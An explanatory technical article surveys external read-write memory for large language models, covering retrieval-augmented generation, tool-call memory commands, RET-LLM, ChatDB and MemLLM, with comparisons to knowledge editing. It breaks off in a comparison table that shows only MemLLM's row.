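# Read-write external memory for large language models

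## Where a language model keeps information

Read-write external memory is a store of information outside a large language model that the model can add to, correct and consult while it works. A large language model is a computer program that produces text, used to run chatbots, coding assistants and software agents that may work on one task for hours. It already keeps information in the numbers set during training and in the text it is processing. Since 2023, some researchers have argued that a model also needs a separate memory with commands for writing and reading. Others think ordinary text files, longer inputs or changes to the network itself are more promising.

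### Weights

A language model works on tokens. A token can be a whole word, a piece of a word, a single character or even a byte, and for Claude models it averages about 3.5 English characters, according to the *Glossary* of Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. The model's one basic operation is to compute, from the tokens so far, a probability for every token that could come next:

p(next token | tokens so far; θ)

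Here θ stands for the weights, the numbers (billions of them in a large model) that the network multiplies and adds to turn input into output. Software then picks one of the more likely tokens, appends it to the text and runs the computation again.

Pretraining sets the weights. The training program has the model predict each next token in a huge body of text, and after each batch it adjusts the weights slightly to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. The weights come to encode facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France, without anyone entering them by hand, because encoding them helps the model predict many sentences better.

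Researchers call the knowledge stored in a model's weights parametric memory, because weights are also called parameters. This memory holds a lot of information. *Memory in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments in which models completed factual statements without any outside text. It also reviews later work that traced much of this recall to the network's feed-forward layers, which behave roughly like a table of keys and values, although the table has no row that a person could simply look up and edit.

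The weights also stop changing when training stops. According to its *Claude Fable 5.1* page, Anthropic released the model on September 1, 2026, with training data that ends in June. Its weights therefore contain no information about events from that July. The newer Fable 5.2 has the same knowledge cutoff, according to Anthropic's *Models overview*.

Developers can change a pretrained model's weights by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on additional data. Fine-tuning turns a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions, and it can also add knowledge of a specialized field. But it is a clumsy way to change one fact. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a country's new head of state. To add the name to the weights, a developer has to retrain the model, patch it with further training, or use a technique for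 editing facts inside the network, and each of these can disturb other abilities. The review also notes that one set of weights serves millions of users, so it has no natural place to store what a single user mentioned last week.

### The context window

A model can receive last week's conversation only as text in its context window, which is the limited amount of text, measured in tokens, that it can take into account at once. The developer's instructions, the conversation so far, any documents and images, and the answer the model is producing all count toward the limit. Anthropic's current models all have windows of one million tokens, which is about 555,000 words, or about the length of *War and Peace*.

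A model's accuracy and recall fall as the number of tokens in the window grows, an effect that Anthropic's *Context windows* page calls "context rot". If the input alone exceeds the window, the system rejects the request. Developers of long-running applications therefore often use compaction, which replaces earlier text with a shorter summary but loses some detail.

A language model keeps nothing from one request to the next, though chat products hide this. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers, gives an example. A program sends the greeting "Hello, Claude", which comes to 12 input tokens with its formatting, and receives "Hello!" back. To ask next what language models are, the program sends the saved greeting and reply along with the new question, which brings the input to 30 tokens. If it sent only the question, the model could not connect it with the greeting. Anthropic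 has a trial feature that holds the conversation on its own servers, but a conversation there expires five minutes after the last request.

When a session ends and no program brings its text back, the model loses whatever it worked out, because the session did not change its weights. Zhou, Chai and colleagues write that "every new session begins with partial amnesia". In *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, Du (2026) imagines a debugging assistant that works on the same large program for a week. Each Monday it has to rediscover how the folders are laid out, and it may well retry the fix that broke everything on Friday.

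### Vector search and retrieval-augmented generation

One remedy is to keep text in a large collection outside the model and place only the relevant pieces in the window. A program then has to find those pieces, usually with embeddings.

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a piece of text. Developers train the network to give similar lists to related texts, such as a question and a passage that answers it. A program can then compare two texts by arithmetic. Suppose the question "Who leads Peru?" has the embedding (0.9, 0.2), a passage on the Peruvian presidency has (0.8, 0.1), and a passage on llamas has (0.1, 0.9). Multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding the products gives 0.74 for the presidency passage and 0.27 for the llama passage, so the program ranks the presidency passage first, even if it doesn't contain the word "leads". Real embeddings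 have hundreds of numbers or more. Vector search makes this comparison across a whole collection, generally with shortcuts that find the closest embeddings without checking every one.

A vector store measures only similarity. Du points out that it can return the record most like a question but cannot represent what caused what. Databases and other structured stores can answer a query such as "all failures of this service in the last seven days", provided that someone has already designed a schema for them.

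Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, joined vector search to a text generator and gave the combination its name, usually shortened to RAG. They cut Wikipedia, as it stood in December 2018, into 21 million passages of 100 words and computed an embedding d(z) for each passage z. For a question x, a second network computes an embedding q(x), and the system gives each passage a probability that grows with the match:

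p(z | x) ∝ exp(d(z) · q(x))

It keeps the best five or ten. The generator, a network with 400 million weights, then reads the question together with each of these passages. In one of the two versions that the team built, the probability of an answer y is an average over passages, with better matches counting for more:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z), summed over the retrieved passages z

Current systems mostly skip the averaging. They paste the best passages into the context window with the question, and the model generates its answer from that context.

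On Natural Questions, a standard test of factual question answering, the RAG system gave exactly the expected answer 44.5% of the time, compared with 34.5% for a model with 11 billion weights and no access to documents. The generator's own weights also contributed to the RAG system's score. When none of the retrieved passages contained the answer, the system was still right 11.8% of the time.

In another experiment, which bears more directly on memory, Lewis and colleagues listed 82 political leadership positions that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. They asked who held each one, first using a Wikipedia collection from 2016 and then the one from 2018, without retraining the model in between.

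| Collection in use | Correct on 2016 leaders | Correct on 2018 leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, December 2016 | 70% | 4% |
| Wikipedia, December 2018 | 12% | 68% |

Replacing the collection was enough to update the system's answers, but the researchers, not the model, replaced it. They accurately describe the collection as "human-writable", since people edit it and the model reads it. This is still the normal arrangement. *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes RAG as a "stateless, read-only" operation on a static body of text. *CLAG* (2026), a paper on memory for small models, gives much the same description and adds that standard systems treat each query as an independent event. Often a surrounding program, rather than the model, runs the search before the model receives anything.

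### The tool-call loop

A language model only outputs tokens, but it can change things outside itself by producing text that another program runs as a command.

Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* uses a weather lookup as an example. The developer has put a description of a tool named get_weather and its inputs into the context. When a user asks about San Francisco, the model generates a structured request containing the tool's name and the location "San Francisco, CA", and then stops. An ordinary program detects the request, looks up the weather and adds the result, "15 degrees", to the conversation. The model then runs again with the request and the result in its context, and produces either an answer or another request. The loop continues until the output contains no more requests. The program can also return errors this way. If the model leaves out the location, the program can add a message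 about the missing input, and the model usually tries again with the location included.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." All effects on the world come from the program that receives the model's calls, which is called the controller in a memory system. Each call also adds at least one round trip between the model and the program.

The same loop gives a model a memory if a store replaces the weather service. Suppose a user mentions on Monday that a deadline has moved to May 12. The model emits a command to replace the old date, and the controller carries out this memory write. On Thursday, in a new session with nothing from Monday's conversation in the window, the model emits a command to look up the deadline. The controller carries out this memory read by placing "May 12" in the context. The memory API is the fixed set of commands the model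 can use for such operations, together with their syntax.

### Four tests for a memory unit

The literature uses the word "memory" for almost everything described so far. Zhang and colleagues define it as any persistent state that a system writes during training or use and can later address, which takes in the weights as well, and they compare kinds of memory by where the information sits, how long it lasts, how it gets in and out, and how far anyone can control it. The term "memory unit" is narrower. It means a store outside the weights that passes four tests:

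- The model can write to it.
- The model can read from it on demand.
- Single items can change without disturbing the rest.
- The contents outlast the current context.

| | Model can write | Model can read on demand | Single items can change | Outlasts the context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | No; developers change them by training | No separate read step; the weights take part in every computation | Only with difficulty and possible side effects | Yes |
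| Context window | Yes; the model's output joins the text | Yes, without a command | Not by the model, which only adds text; a surrounding program can edit it | No |
| RAG collection | No | Yes, though a surrounding program often runs the search | Yes, by whoever maintains the collection | Yes |

RAG comes closest and fails only on writing. Du's notation makes the gap easy to see. In slightly simplified form, a system with memory does two things at each step t:

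aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ))

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

In the first line, the model π chooses an action a based on the current input x and what the read operation R retrieves from the memory M. In the second, the update operation U produces the next state of the memory from the old state, the input, the action and the feedback o that followed. Plain RAG has only the first line, and its M stays the same until a person replaces it. Neither line changes the weights. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) includes fixed weights in its definition, under which memory influences behavior through what the system retrieves.

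*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the border between RAG and memory as increasingly blurred, partly because newer RAG systems let the model control when and what to search. It mentions a retrieval system, HippoRAG, that both the RAG and memory research communities count as their own. The four tests settle most such cases by what the system does. If a retrieval system gives the model a command to add to and correct the collection, it contains a memory unit, whatever its makers call it. Even a plain text file that the model can open and edit passes the tests, though the researchers who proposed the first memory units had further properties in mind.

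### Four positions

The tests do not settle what form a memory should take or whether a model needs a separate one, and there are four competing answers.

- A structured store with formal commands. The model records facts in a fixed format, for instance as triples of subject, relation and object such as (Washington D.C., capital of, United States), and uses a small command language made for that store.
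- Text and files handled with general tools. The model keeps notes in ordinary prose, with no fixed schema, and manages them with the same tools that it uses for any other file.
- Keeping the full record. The system saves everything that happened and puts it back into the context window, all of it if it fits, so that the model never has to choose what to write down.
- Memory built into the network. Information goes into the weights or into the network's internal states, and reading it takes no command. This line of work is older than today's language models: Du traces it to the Neural Turing Machines of 2014, networks with a built-in block of memory that they could learn to read and write.

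Surveys of the field classify memory differently. Hu and colleagues sort memories by the form they are stored in: discrete items that a person can inspect, the weights, or the network's hidden states. This puts a database of triples and a folder of notes in the same class. *Agent Memory* (2026) classifies systems by how they build and consult memory, separating long contexts, two kinds of RAG, and designs in which the model itself calls the memory operations. Du describes hybrid stores that combine these approaches as the norm in production.

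## The argument for a separate memory unit and the first designs

In *RET-LLM* (2023), Modarressi, Imani and colleagues argued that large language models "lack a dedicated memory unit". They accepted that the models hold a great deal of knowledge but objected that it is implicit. Training on many sentences about Meta makes a model more likely to continue "The CEO of Meta is" with the right name, but no step in training stores that fact as an item, and no later step looks it up. They thought a memory should both store facts and look them up. Most earlier systems called memories only did the lookup, fetching documents as RAG does.

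A year later, the same group made its criticism more specific in *MemLLM* (Modarressi, Köksal and colleagues, 2024), which pointed out that the information stored in weights is least reliable for people and events that rarely appear in the training text, and that it goes out of date. RAG can supply newer facts, but a single fact may be spread over many passages. Anyone correcting it must find and change them all, or a search may return contradictory passages.

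### What a memory should be able to do

The RET-LLM team listed the properties that they wanted from a memory unit:

- The model can read it and write to it, so that it can keep something it came across while working, without waiting for a person to add it.
- It scales. A store on disk can grow by millions of items while the network and its context window stay the same size.
- Someone can update it, because facts such as who holds an office change, and retraining a network for each change is slow and expensive.
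- People can interpret it. If an answer is wrong, they can look up the stored item behind it and see whether the fault lies there.
- It can combine facts from different sources. One document may name one employee of a company and a second document another, and a question about the company's staff needs both.
- It is open to sources other than text. A fact taken from a spreadsheet or an image should be as usable as one taken from a sentence.

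RAG already meets several of these requirements. It falls short on writing and on combining information from many passages, since a search that returns the five best passages will miss an employee mentioned only in the sixth.

### Where the triples came from

To get these properties the team stored knowledge as triples, and they credited the idea to Davidsonian semantics, an account of action sentences that the American philosopher Donald Davidson published in 1967. Wellwood (2026), in *Events and Argument Structure*, explains the puzzle behind it. "Jones buttered the toast in the kitchen" clearly implies "Jones buttered the toast". But if buttering is a relation among three things in the first sentence and between two in the second, then formally these are two different relations, and no rule of logic leads from one to the other. Davidson's solution was to suppose that the sentence describes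 a hidden event, e:

∃e [Butter(e, Jones, toast) & In(e, kitchen)]

In words, there is an event of Jones buttering the toast, and that event is in the kitchen. The implication follows by dropping the second condition. We can add any number of further details (at midnight, with a knife) to the formula in the same way.

RET-LLM borrowed little of Davidson's theory. A triple such as (Jones, buttered, toast) records the relation and its two participants but leaves out the event, which was Davidson's innovation. The triple therefore has no place to record that Jones buttered the toast in the kitchen. It has no place for a date either, so if a table contains two triples that name different people as president of the United States, nothing in either row shows which one is out of date.

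The theory does offer a way around this. In a later version by Terence Parsons, which Wellwood also describes, each participant gets a condition of its own:

∃e [Butter(e) & Agent(e, Jones) & Patient(e, toast) & In(e, kitchen)]

Every condition after the first connects the event to exactly one thing, so a table of triples could hold the whole sentence if the event had a label: (event 17, type, buttering), (event 17, agent, Jones), (event 17, patient, toast), (event 17, place, kitchen). But one short sentence then takes up four rows, which have to be put back together when the table is read. RET-LLM uses simpler triples, without event labels.

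### How RET-LLM works

The system consists of a language model, a table with three columns, and a controller that passes text between the user, the model and the table. The user deals only with the controller and never sees the memory commands.

There are two commands. Leaving aside some brackets, they look like this:

MEM_WRITE{first argument >> relation >> second argument}

MEM_READ{first argument >> relation >> second argument}

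The model fills all three slots to write an entry. To read, it fills any one or two slots and leaves the rest blank for the information it needs, which gives six possible query patterns. A query with only "Meta" in the last slot retrieves every entry in which Meta is the second argument. A query with "Mark Zuckerberg" in the first slot and "Meta" in the last retrieves the relation between them.

The paper's own example is the fact that Mark Zuckerberg is CEO of Meta. The write goes as follows:

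1. The controller passes the sentence to the model.
2. The model outputs MEM_WRITE{Mark Zuckerberg >> CEO >> Meta}.
3. The controller recognizes the command and adds a row to the table. It also stores an embedding of each of the three parts, for use in later searches.

Some time later the user asks who runs Meta, and the original sentence is no longer in the context window:

1. The model outputs MEM_READ{ >> CEO >> Meta}, with the first slot blank.
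2. The controller searches the table for rows with exactly "CEO" in the second column and "Meta" in the third.
3. It appends the matching triple to the model's text.
4. The model continues from there and produces the answer, "Mark Zuckerberg".

If the query had contained "chief executive", the exact search would have found nothing. The controller then falls back on similarity, using locality-sensitive hashing, one of the shortcuts for vector search. In a common version, a program draws random planes through the space of embeddings and gives each embedding a code that records which side of each plane it lies on. Two embeddings separated by an angle α fall on the same side of a random plane with probability 1 − α/180°, so with b planes they share a whole code with probability

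(1 − α/180°)ᵇ

With eight planes, two embeddings 20 degrees apart have about a 39% chance of getting the same code, and two at right angles have a 0.4% chance. The program searches only items with the same code, and it can repeat the search with new planes to find neighbors it missed. The fallback lets the system handle synonyms, but it also brings back some of the vagueness that the table was meant to remove. If the table has no row for Meta's chief financial officer, a question about that person might well retrieve the chief executive.

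An ordinary language model isn't trained to produce these commands, so the team trained one to do it. They started from Alpaca-7B, a model with seven billion weights that Stanford researchers had trained to follow instructions, and fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The training fitted on a single graphics card. A program generated the training examples by linking invented people to companies through five relations. A write example contains a statement about several people with the same relation to the same company, followed by the matching commands. A read example contains a question, the query, the search result and the answer.

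Training reduces a loss, a measure of how badly the model predicted the text. Here the loss covered only the text that the model has to produce itself, which is the commands in a write example, and the query and final answer in a read example. The controller supplies everything else, so the model did not need to learn to predict it.

The evidence that this works is thin. The paper shows a handful of examples and gives no scores. In one of them, plain Alpaca has all the relevant sentences in its context window and still gets the question wrong, while RET-LLM answers correctly from its table. But the examples came from the same generator as the training data, and plain Alpaca had never trained on such questions, so part of the difference may be due to training rather than memory. A second copy of Alpaca, fine-tuned to answer from the context, would have been a fairer comparison. In another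 example, Alpaca names a former US president, while RET-LLM names the current one after an update to its table. Lewis and colleagues had done the same kind of updating experiment, but they replaced a whole copy of Wikipedia rather than a single row.

The team promised a fuller test on real data, and later ran it on a different system, MemLLM. They now call RET-LLM a concept paper and regard MemLLM as its replacement. They also presented RET-LLM as a poster at a 2024 workshop.

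### ChatDB and the use of SQL

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2023) proposed a similar design in *ChatDB*, but for a different reason. In multi-step reasoning, each step depends on the one before, so errors accumulate if every step relies on an approximate vector search. They wanted a memory with exact operations, so they connected a model to an ordinary database, which the model controls by writing SQL, the standard language for database queries.

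The model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, then a model behind ChatGPT. The researchers did not train it further but put worked examples in its prompt. For each request, the model first decides whether it needs the database and, if so, drafts a list of steps with an SQL statement for each. A program runs the statements in order, and the model can rewrite a later statement based on earlier results. At the end, the model summarizes the outcome for the user. The researchers call this sequence a chain of memory.

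Their test case was a simulated fruit shop, and a returned purchase shows why the steps have to run in order. The record of the return gives the customer's name, John Doe, and the purchase date, January 5, but not the items he bought. The first statement looks up the number of the sale, which is 9. The second finds the items in sale 9, which are ten units of one fruit and nine of another. The third adds these back to the stock, and the last two delete the items and then the sale itself.

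The shop's history was 70 records of purchases, sales, price changes and returns. ChatDB processed them one at a time and then answered 50 questions using only the database. The baseline was the same model with all 70 records in its context window.

| | Easy questions (15) | Hard questions (35) | All 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo with the full record | 10 | 1 | 11 (22%) |
| ChatDB | 13 | 28 | 41 (82%) |

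Memory explains only part of this enormous gap, because the hard questions mostly call for arithmetic. For a sale of 9 kg of apples at $3.80 and 4 kg of cherries at $1.30, the baseline calculated a total of $39.10 instead of $39.40. In ChatDB, the database does the arithmetic. To find the average weight of a sale, the model wrote one query for the total weight (278 kg), one for the number of sales (28) and one to divide the first by the second. The baseline tried to list and add everything in prose, found 18 sales, and ran out of tokens. GPT-3.5 Turbo could handle 4,096 tokens in all, and the records took up about 3,300, which left fewer than 800 for the question and the calculations for a month of sales. A baseline with a calculator and a longer context window would surely have done better, but this experiment doesn't show by how much.

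Hu and colleagues also claim that database steps are free from errors and that ChatDB could in theory handle an unlimited history. The database does execute each statement exactly, but the model can write the wrong statement, and ChatDB still got nine questions wrong, two of them easy. A wrong statement that writes to the database may also do lasting damage, and even a correct one can lose information. After the return above, the sales table has no trace of John Doe's purchase, so ChatDB could not answer a later question about how often customers return fruit unless another table or a log had kept a record of it.

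The two systems make opposite choices about the command language.

| | RET-LLM | ChatDB |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | Two, made for this store | SQL |
| How the model comes to use them | Fine-tuning on synthetic examples | Examples in the prompt |
| Store | One table of triples for any subject | Several linked tables designed for the task |
| Search | Exact match, then similarity | Exact conditions |
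| Can delete items and calculate | No | Yes |

SQL has a large practical advantage, in that models have already met it many times in pretraining. A custom language has to be taught. On the other hand, someone has to design the tables before ChatDB can store anything, whereas a triple will take a fact about a fruit shop or a president without preparation. In MemLLM, Modarressi and colleagues criticize systems like ChatDB on this ground: they depend on prompts that developers must adapt to each task and each model. That objection has probably lost some force as models have become better at following instructions and writing code, since a model can now draft the tables itself. (Hu and colleagues already mentioned this option.)

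### Are weights and context already a memory?

The case for a separate memory unit is that neither a network's weights nor its context window lets anyone write, inspect and correct single items. A critic can object that the network already has memory in the ordinary sense, since it can name the capital of France and its context window holds whatever happened in the past hour. The lack of control is easy to accept for the context window, because a model can add text there but cannot change what is already in it. Windows have grown about 250-fold since ChatDB's 4,096 tokens, and the fruit shop's records would fill a third of one percent of a current one. Du argues that a longer window still provides no storage between sessions, no way to organize months of history, and no control over deletion or access.

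It is harder to argue against storing new facts in the weights, because researchers have become much better at changing them. Knowledge editing alters a network's weights directly so that it gives a new answer to a particular question. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) compared a range of editing methods with a simple alternative that keeps the new facts as text and places the relevant ones in the context. After a long series of edits, a reasoning model with eight billion weights gave the new answer 90% of the time with the text store and 46% with the best editing method. Several other editing methods scored zero because they had ruined the model. When a question required reasoning from the new fact, the text store scored 45% and the best editing method 8%.

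They also propose an explanation. An edit shifts the network's internal signals a little in many directions at once, and what counts is the size of the shift compared with the normal signal in each direction:

R = √n · |c| / σ

Here c is the shift along one direction, and σ/√n is the typical strength of the signal there, measured over n inputs. In one layer of Llama 3.1, a widely used open model, σ is about 4,900 in the strongest direction and 0.00004 in the weakest. A shift too small to matter in the strongest direction would overwhelm the signal in the weakest, and further edits add to the shift. The researchers present this as a hypothesis that others could refute. They also found that their own approach, fetching text, slows down every answer, while edited weights do not.

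Newer editors have made the claim that weights cannot be written item by item a good deal weaker than it was in 2023. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, studied methods that keep a running average of the adjustments that past edits called for and use it to rescale each new one, so that successive edits interfere with each other far less. Their own method, StableEdit, makes an edit in a tenth of a second. After 20,000 edits to a Llama model, it scored about 91% on the edited facts in one test, and after 500,000 edits it scored about 72% in another. Performance on a set of general language tasks was roughly unchanged up to 30,000 edits. Ren and colleagues did not test this method, and Ma and colleagues compared it only with other editors, so it is not known how it compares with a text store.

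Edited weights are also hard to inspect. There is no way to list what half a million edits have left in a network. One can only test it with questions, and the usual ones may miss the damage. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 edits to a model, and its score on a broad knowledge test stayed the same to four decimal places. He also measured how strongly the model favored its own remembered answer over one given in a retrieved passage. On facts he had never edited, the spread of this measure shrank by 36%, which means the model had become less selective about which documents to rely on. If that holds more widely, it is a problem for any plan to combine edited weights with an external store, because the edits would impair the model's use of what it reads from the store.

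A system with a separate store can also detect that a fact is missing, because an exact search for an absent row returns nothing. *Route to Remember* (2026) tested training a user's history into a model's weights. The model recalled recent material very well, but it lost older facts and could not tell when a fact had never been recorded. The paper proposes having the model answer from its weights first and then checking the answer against a text store.

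### The opposite objection

Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026) criticize external memory from the opposite direction in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*. They grant that external stores are easy to inspect and delete from, and that developers were right to ship them, but they deny that filling a store amounts to learning. Someone who writes a lesson in a diary can use it only when they consult the diary, and an agent with a thousand stored notes starts each session with the same network it had on its first day.

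They back this up with a small calculation. Suppose a field has k basic concepts, and the task is to combine them in pairs by a rule that the model did not learn in training. If the store contains a pair, the system gets it right. On the remaining pairs the unchanged model reaches an accuracy of at most a. To reach an overall accuracy of t, the store then needs at least

n ≥ (t − a)/(1 − a) · k(k − 1)/2

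examples. With 100 concepts there are 4,950 pairs, and if the model gets half of the unfamiliar ones right, a target of 90% requires 3,960 stored examples. A model that learned the rule through training might need far fewer. But everything depends on a. If the model can work out the rule from a few examples in its context, or if someone has written the rule down in the store, a may already be above the target and the requirement disappears. Today's models are often good at this, and Xu and colleagues have no experiment with a leading model to show how often the condition holds. Their point about the unchanged network stands regardless.

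Taken literally, the 2023 complaint is still true of the network itself, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a trained model as a "memory-free" function. The complaint is no longer true of the products built around such networks, many of which now come with memory tools. The idea of a separate store that people can read and correct has become common, and *Learning to Remember* (2026) treats plain text, vector databases and graphs of linked facts as versions of it.

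That is a broader category than the one RET-LLM set out to describe. The paper's list of properties is a good argument for keeping memory outside the weights, but a much weaker one for using triples or special commands. A folder of notes can also grow, and a person can read and correct it. Combining facts is harder with notes. To get the 278 kg of fruit from a month of written notes, a model has to find every sale and add them up, or write a program that does.

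## MemLLM: a model trained to issue read and write commands

Modarressi and colleagues posted MemLLM, the successor to RET-LLM, in 2024 and published it in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025, along with the code. MemLLM keeps RET-LLM's triples and special commands but changes the store, the training and when the model reads.

MemLLM uses two copies of Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion weights. The team fine-tuned one copy to write facts to memory and the other to read them.

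### Three linked tables

MemLLM uses three linked tables instead of RET-LLM's single table. One lists entities, such as people, places and works, each with a name and an embedding. Another lists relations in the same way. The third stores each triple as reference numbers that point to entries in the other two.

| Table | Example rows |
|---|---|
| Entities | 1: Washington D.C., with its embedding |
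| | 2: United States, with its embedding |
| Relations | 1: capital of, with its embedding |
| Triples | entity 1, relation 1, entity 2 |

This saves a lot of space, because a name such as "United States" occurs in a huge number of triples, but the store keeps its text and embedding only once.

A query takes one of two forms:

(subject, relation, ?)

(?, relation, object)

The first form retrieves the country when given "Washington D.C." and "capital of", and the second retrieves the city when given "capital of" and "United States". RET-LLM allowed six query patterns, but MemLLM always requires a relation and one entity. The model therefore cannot look up how two entities are related or retrieve everything stored about the United States, though that much text would probably overflow its context window anyway.

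The controller compares the query with the stored names by cosine similarity, which is the product of two embeddings divided by their lengths:

cos(a, b) = a · b / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction. For a query with subject s′ and relation r′, the controller first collects every stored entity s and relation r that is similar enough:

cos(s, s′) ≥ τₑ and cos(r, r′) ≥ τᵣ

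It then looks for triples that combine one of these entities with one of these relations, and keeps a triple only if the average also passes a threshold:

½ [cos(s, s′) + cos(r, r′)] ≥ τ

The answer is the list of objects in the remaining triples. The second query form works the same way, with subject and object swapped.

Suppose the thresholds are 0.7 for the name, 0.7 for the relation and 0.85 for their average. A query for "Washington DC", without the periods, might match the stored name at 0.96 and the relation at 1, which averages 0.98 and passes. A triple that matches at 0.75 and 0.80 passes the first two tests, but its average of 0.775 fails the third. A loose match on either the name or the relation therefore passes only when the other is nearly exact. The rule does not rank newer facts higher, so an outdated name is returned along with the current one, and the model reading the results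 has to choose between them.

### A write and a read, step by step

The write model works through a text in order and outputs the facts that each sentence adds. For the sentence "Washington D.C. is the capital of the United States", a write goes like this:

1. The controller gives the model the sentence, together with the text before it.
2. The model outputs a write command containing Washington D.C. >> capital of >> United States. If the sentence contains more facts, the command contains more triples.
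3. The controller adds any new names and their embeddings to the first two tables, and then adds a row of three reference numbers to the third.

The earlier text matters because the next sentence may well begin with "It".

RET-LLM read from its memory when a user asked a question. MemLLM can read in the middle of a sentence that it is generating. The team's example concerns an album by the Italian singer Tiziano Ferro. Suppose that the text has given the album's title and has reached the point where the singer's name belongs:

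1. The read model outputs a read command with the title as the subject, "performer" as the relation and a blank for the object.
2. The controller pauses the model, runs the query and places the result after the command.
3. The model continues the sentence with "Tiziano Ferro".
4. When the model needs another fact, such as the record label, it issues a new read command, and the controller removes the old command and its results from the context.

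The last step stops old results from piling up in the context window. The singer's name stays because it is now part of the sentence, but if the query also returned other names, the model would have to repeat the query to retrieve them.

### Training examples from annotated text

Ordinary text contains no memory commands, so the training data had to come from documents with the facts already marked. MemLLM uses Re-DocRED, a collection of Wikipedia passages in which annotators labeled the entities and 96 types of relation between them.

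Each training example for write commands pairs a sentence and its preceding text with the triples that the model should extract. A triple is included only if both of its entities have appeared by the end of that sentence and at least one of them is in the sentence itself.

A read call goes directly before an entity's name if an annotated triple connects that entity to one the passage has already mentioned. The query contains the earlier entity and the relation. In the album example, the title comes first and a triple connects it to Tiziano Ferro, so a read call goes just before his name. A triple that connects the singer to a town mentioned three sentences later does not qualify at this point, because the model can't form a query from a town that hasn't appeared yet.

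As in RET-LLM, the training loss counts only the tokens that the model must learn to produce:

L = −Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

Here m is 1 for those tokens and 0 for the rest. A read example has four segments:

| Segment of a read example | Counts toward the loss |
|---|---|
| Text before the call | No |
| The query | Yes |
| Results from the memory | No |
| Text after the results, up to the next call | Yes |

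If the results counted toward the training loss, training would push the model to memorize the store's contents, even though the store is supposed to make that unnecessary.

Two other choices are meant to keep the reader from relying on its memory too much or too little. The training queries run against an imperfect memory, with gaps and irrelevant entries. A reader trained only on perfect results would learn to copy whatever came back, and it would fail in use because a memory filled by a model is never perfect. The training data also includes counterfactual documents, in which other names replace the real ones. Mistral-7B may already be able to name the artist who recorded a famous album without using the memory. When a document credits the album to somebody else, only the memory gives the right answer.

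### Perplexity with and without the memory

Modarressi and colleagues measured how much the memory helps with perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens it is

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁))

Perplexity is the inverse of the average probability a model gives the correct token. The average is geometric, so a few very bad guesses weigh heavily. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1 has a perplexity of 1, and one that always splits its probability equally among four tokens, one of them correct, has a perplexity of 4.

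A table of facts doesn't help predict most tokens in a passage, such as "the" or "released", so the relevant measure is perplexity on target entities, the names that a read call could have supplied. Running the write model over all of Wikipedia produced 111 million triples. Enabling this memory lowered the perplexity on target entities from 3.510 to 2.986, which means the average probability of a correct token rose from 28% to 33%.

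This gain is modest, especially given that most of the answers should have been in the store. Re-DocRED's passages come from Wikipedia, so the write model had very probably processed the articles behind the test passages.

To find out what went wrong, the team replaced the system's own steps with correct ones taken from the annotations. The analysis starts from a configuration with a perplexity of 2.596 on target entities, and the corrections bring it down to 1.194, which raises the average probability from 39% to 84%. Badly formed queries cost the most. The final correction made little difference, from 1.357 to 1.194. (The paper gives this gap as 0.343, but the subtraction comes to 0.163.)

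So the lookup works well when the model issues the right query, but a model with seven billion weights often issues the wrong one. The reader has to pick the right earlier entity, the right one of 96 relations and the right direction before it has produced the name that the query is about. Its relation also has to match the writer's. If the writer stores a fact under "country" and the reader queries "country of citizenship", the two match only if their embeddings are close enough.

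Another comparison isolates the effect of the write model's mistakes. Perplexity was 1.938 when the write model had filled the memory and 1.364 when the memory held the annotators' triples. The missing and incorrect triples thus lowered the average probability from about 73% to 52%.

### A thousand edits

The second experiment treats the memory as a way to change what a model knows, which puts it in competition with knowledge editing. It uses ZsRE, a set of factual questions that researchers first compiled to test relation extraction. The system receives 1,000 new answers one after another, and three scores then describe the result:

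- Reliability is the share of edited questions that get the new answer.
- Generalization is the same share when the questions have different wording.
- Locality is the share of unrelated questions whose answers stay as they were.

MemLLM scored 0.78, 0.76 and 0.97. The main baselines were two editing methods, GRACE and WISE, which also keep new facts separate from the original weights but store them as numbers inside the network.

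GRACE, described in *Aging with GRACE* (2022), adds a codebook to one layer of the network. Each entry has a key (the network's internal signal for the edited question), a value (a replacement signal that leads to the new answer), and a radius. When a later question produces a signal within the radius of a key, the layer passes on the stored value instead of its usual output. A new edit that lands far from every key gets its own entry. If it lands near a key with the same answer, GRACE widens that key's radius. If the answers differ, GRACE divides the space between the two keys. The method is very precise, but a rephrased question usually produces a signal outside every radius.

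Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *WISE*, tried to fix this weakness. They copy one of the network's large weight matrices and make all the edits in the copy. For each question x, the system then measures how differently the two versions would respond:

Δ(x) = ‖a(x) · (W′ − W)‖

Here a(x) is the input to the matrix, W is the original matrix, and W′ is the edited copy. Training makes Δ large for edited questions and small for others, so the system uses the copy when Δ exceeds a threshold and the original otherwise. To keep edits from overwriting each other, WISE trains groups of edits on different random subsets of the copy's weights, then merges the results.

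Wang and colleagues published scores for both methods after 1,000 edits to LLaMA-2-7B, a model of the same size as MemLLM's:

| Method | Model | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemLLM | Mistral-7B | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
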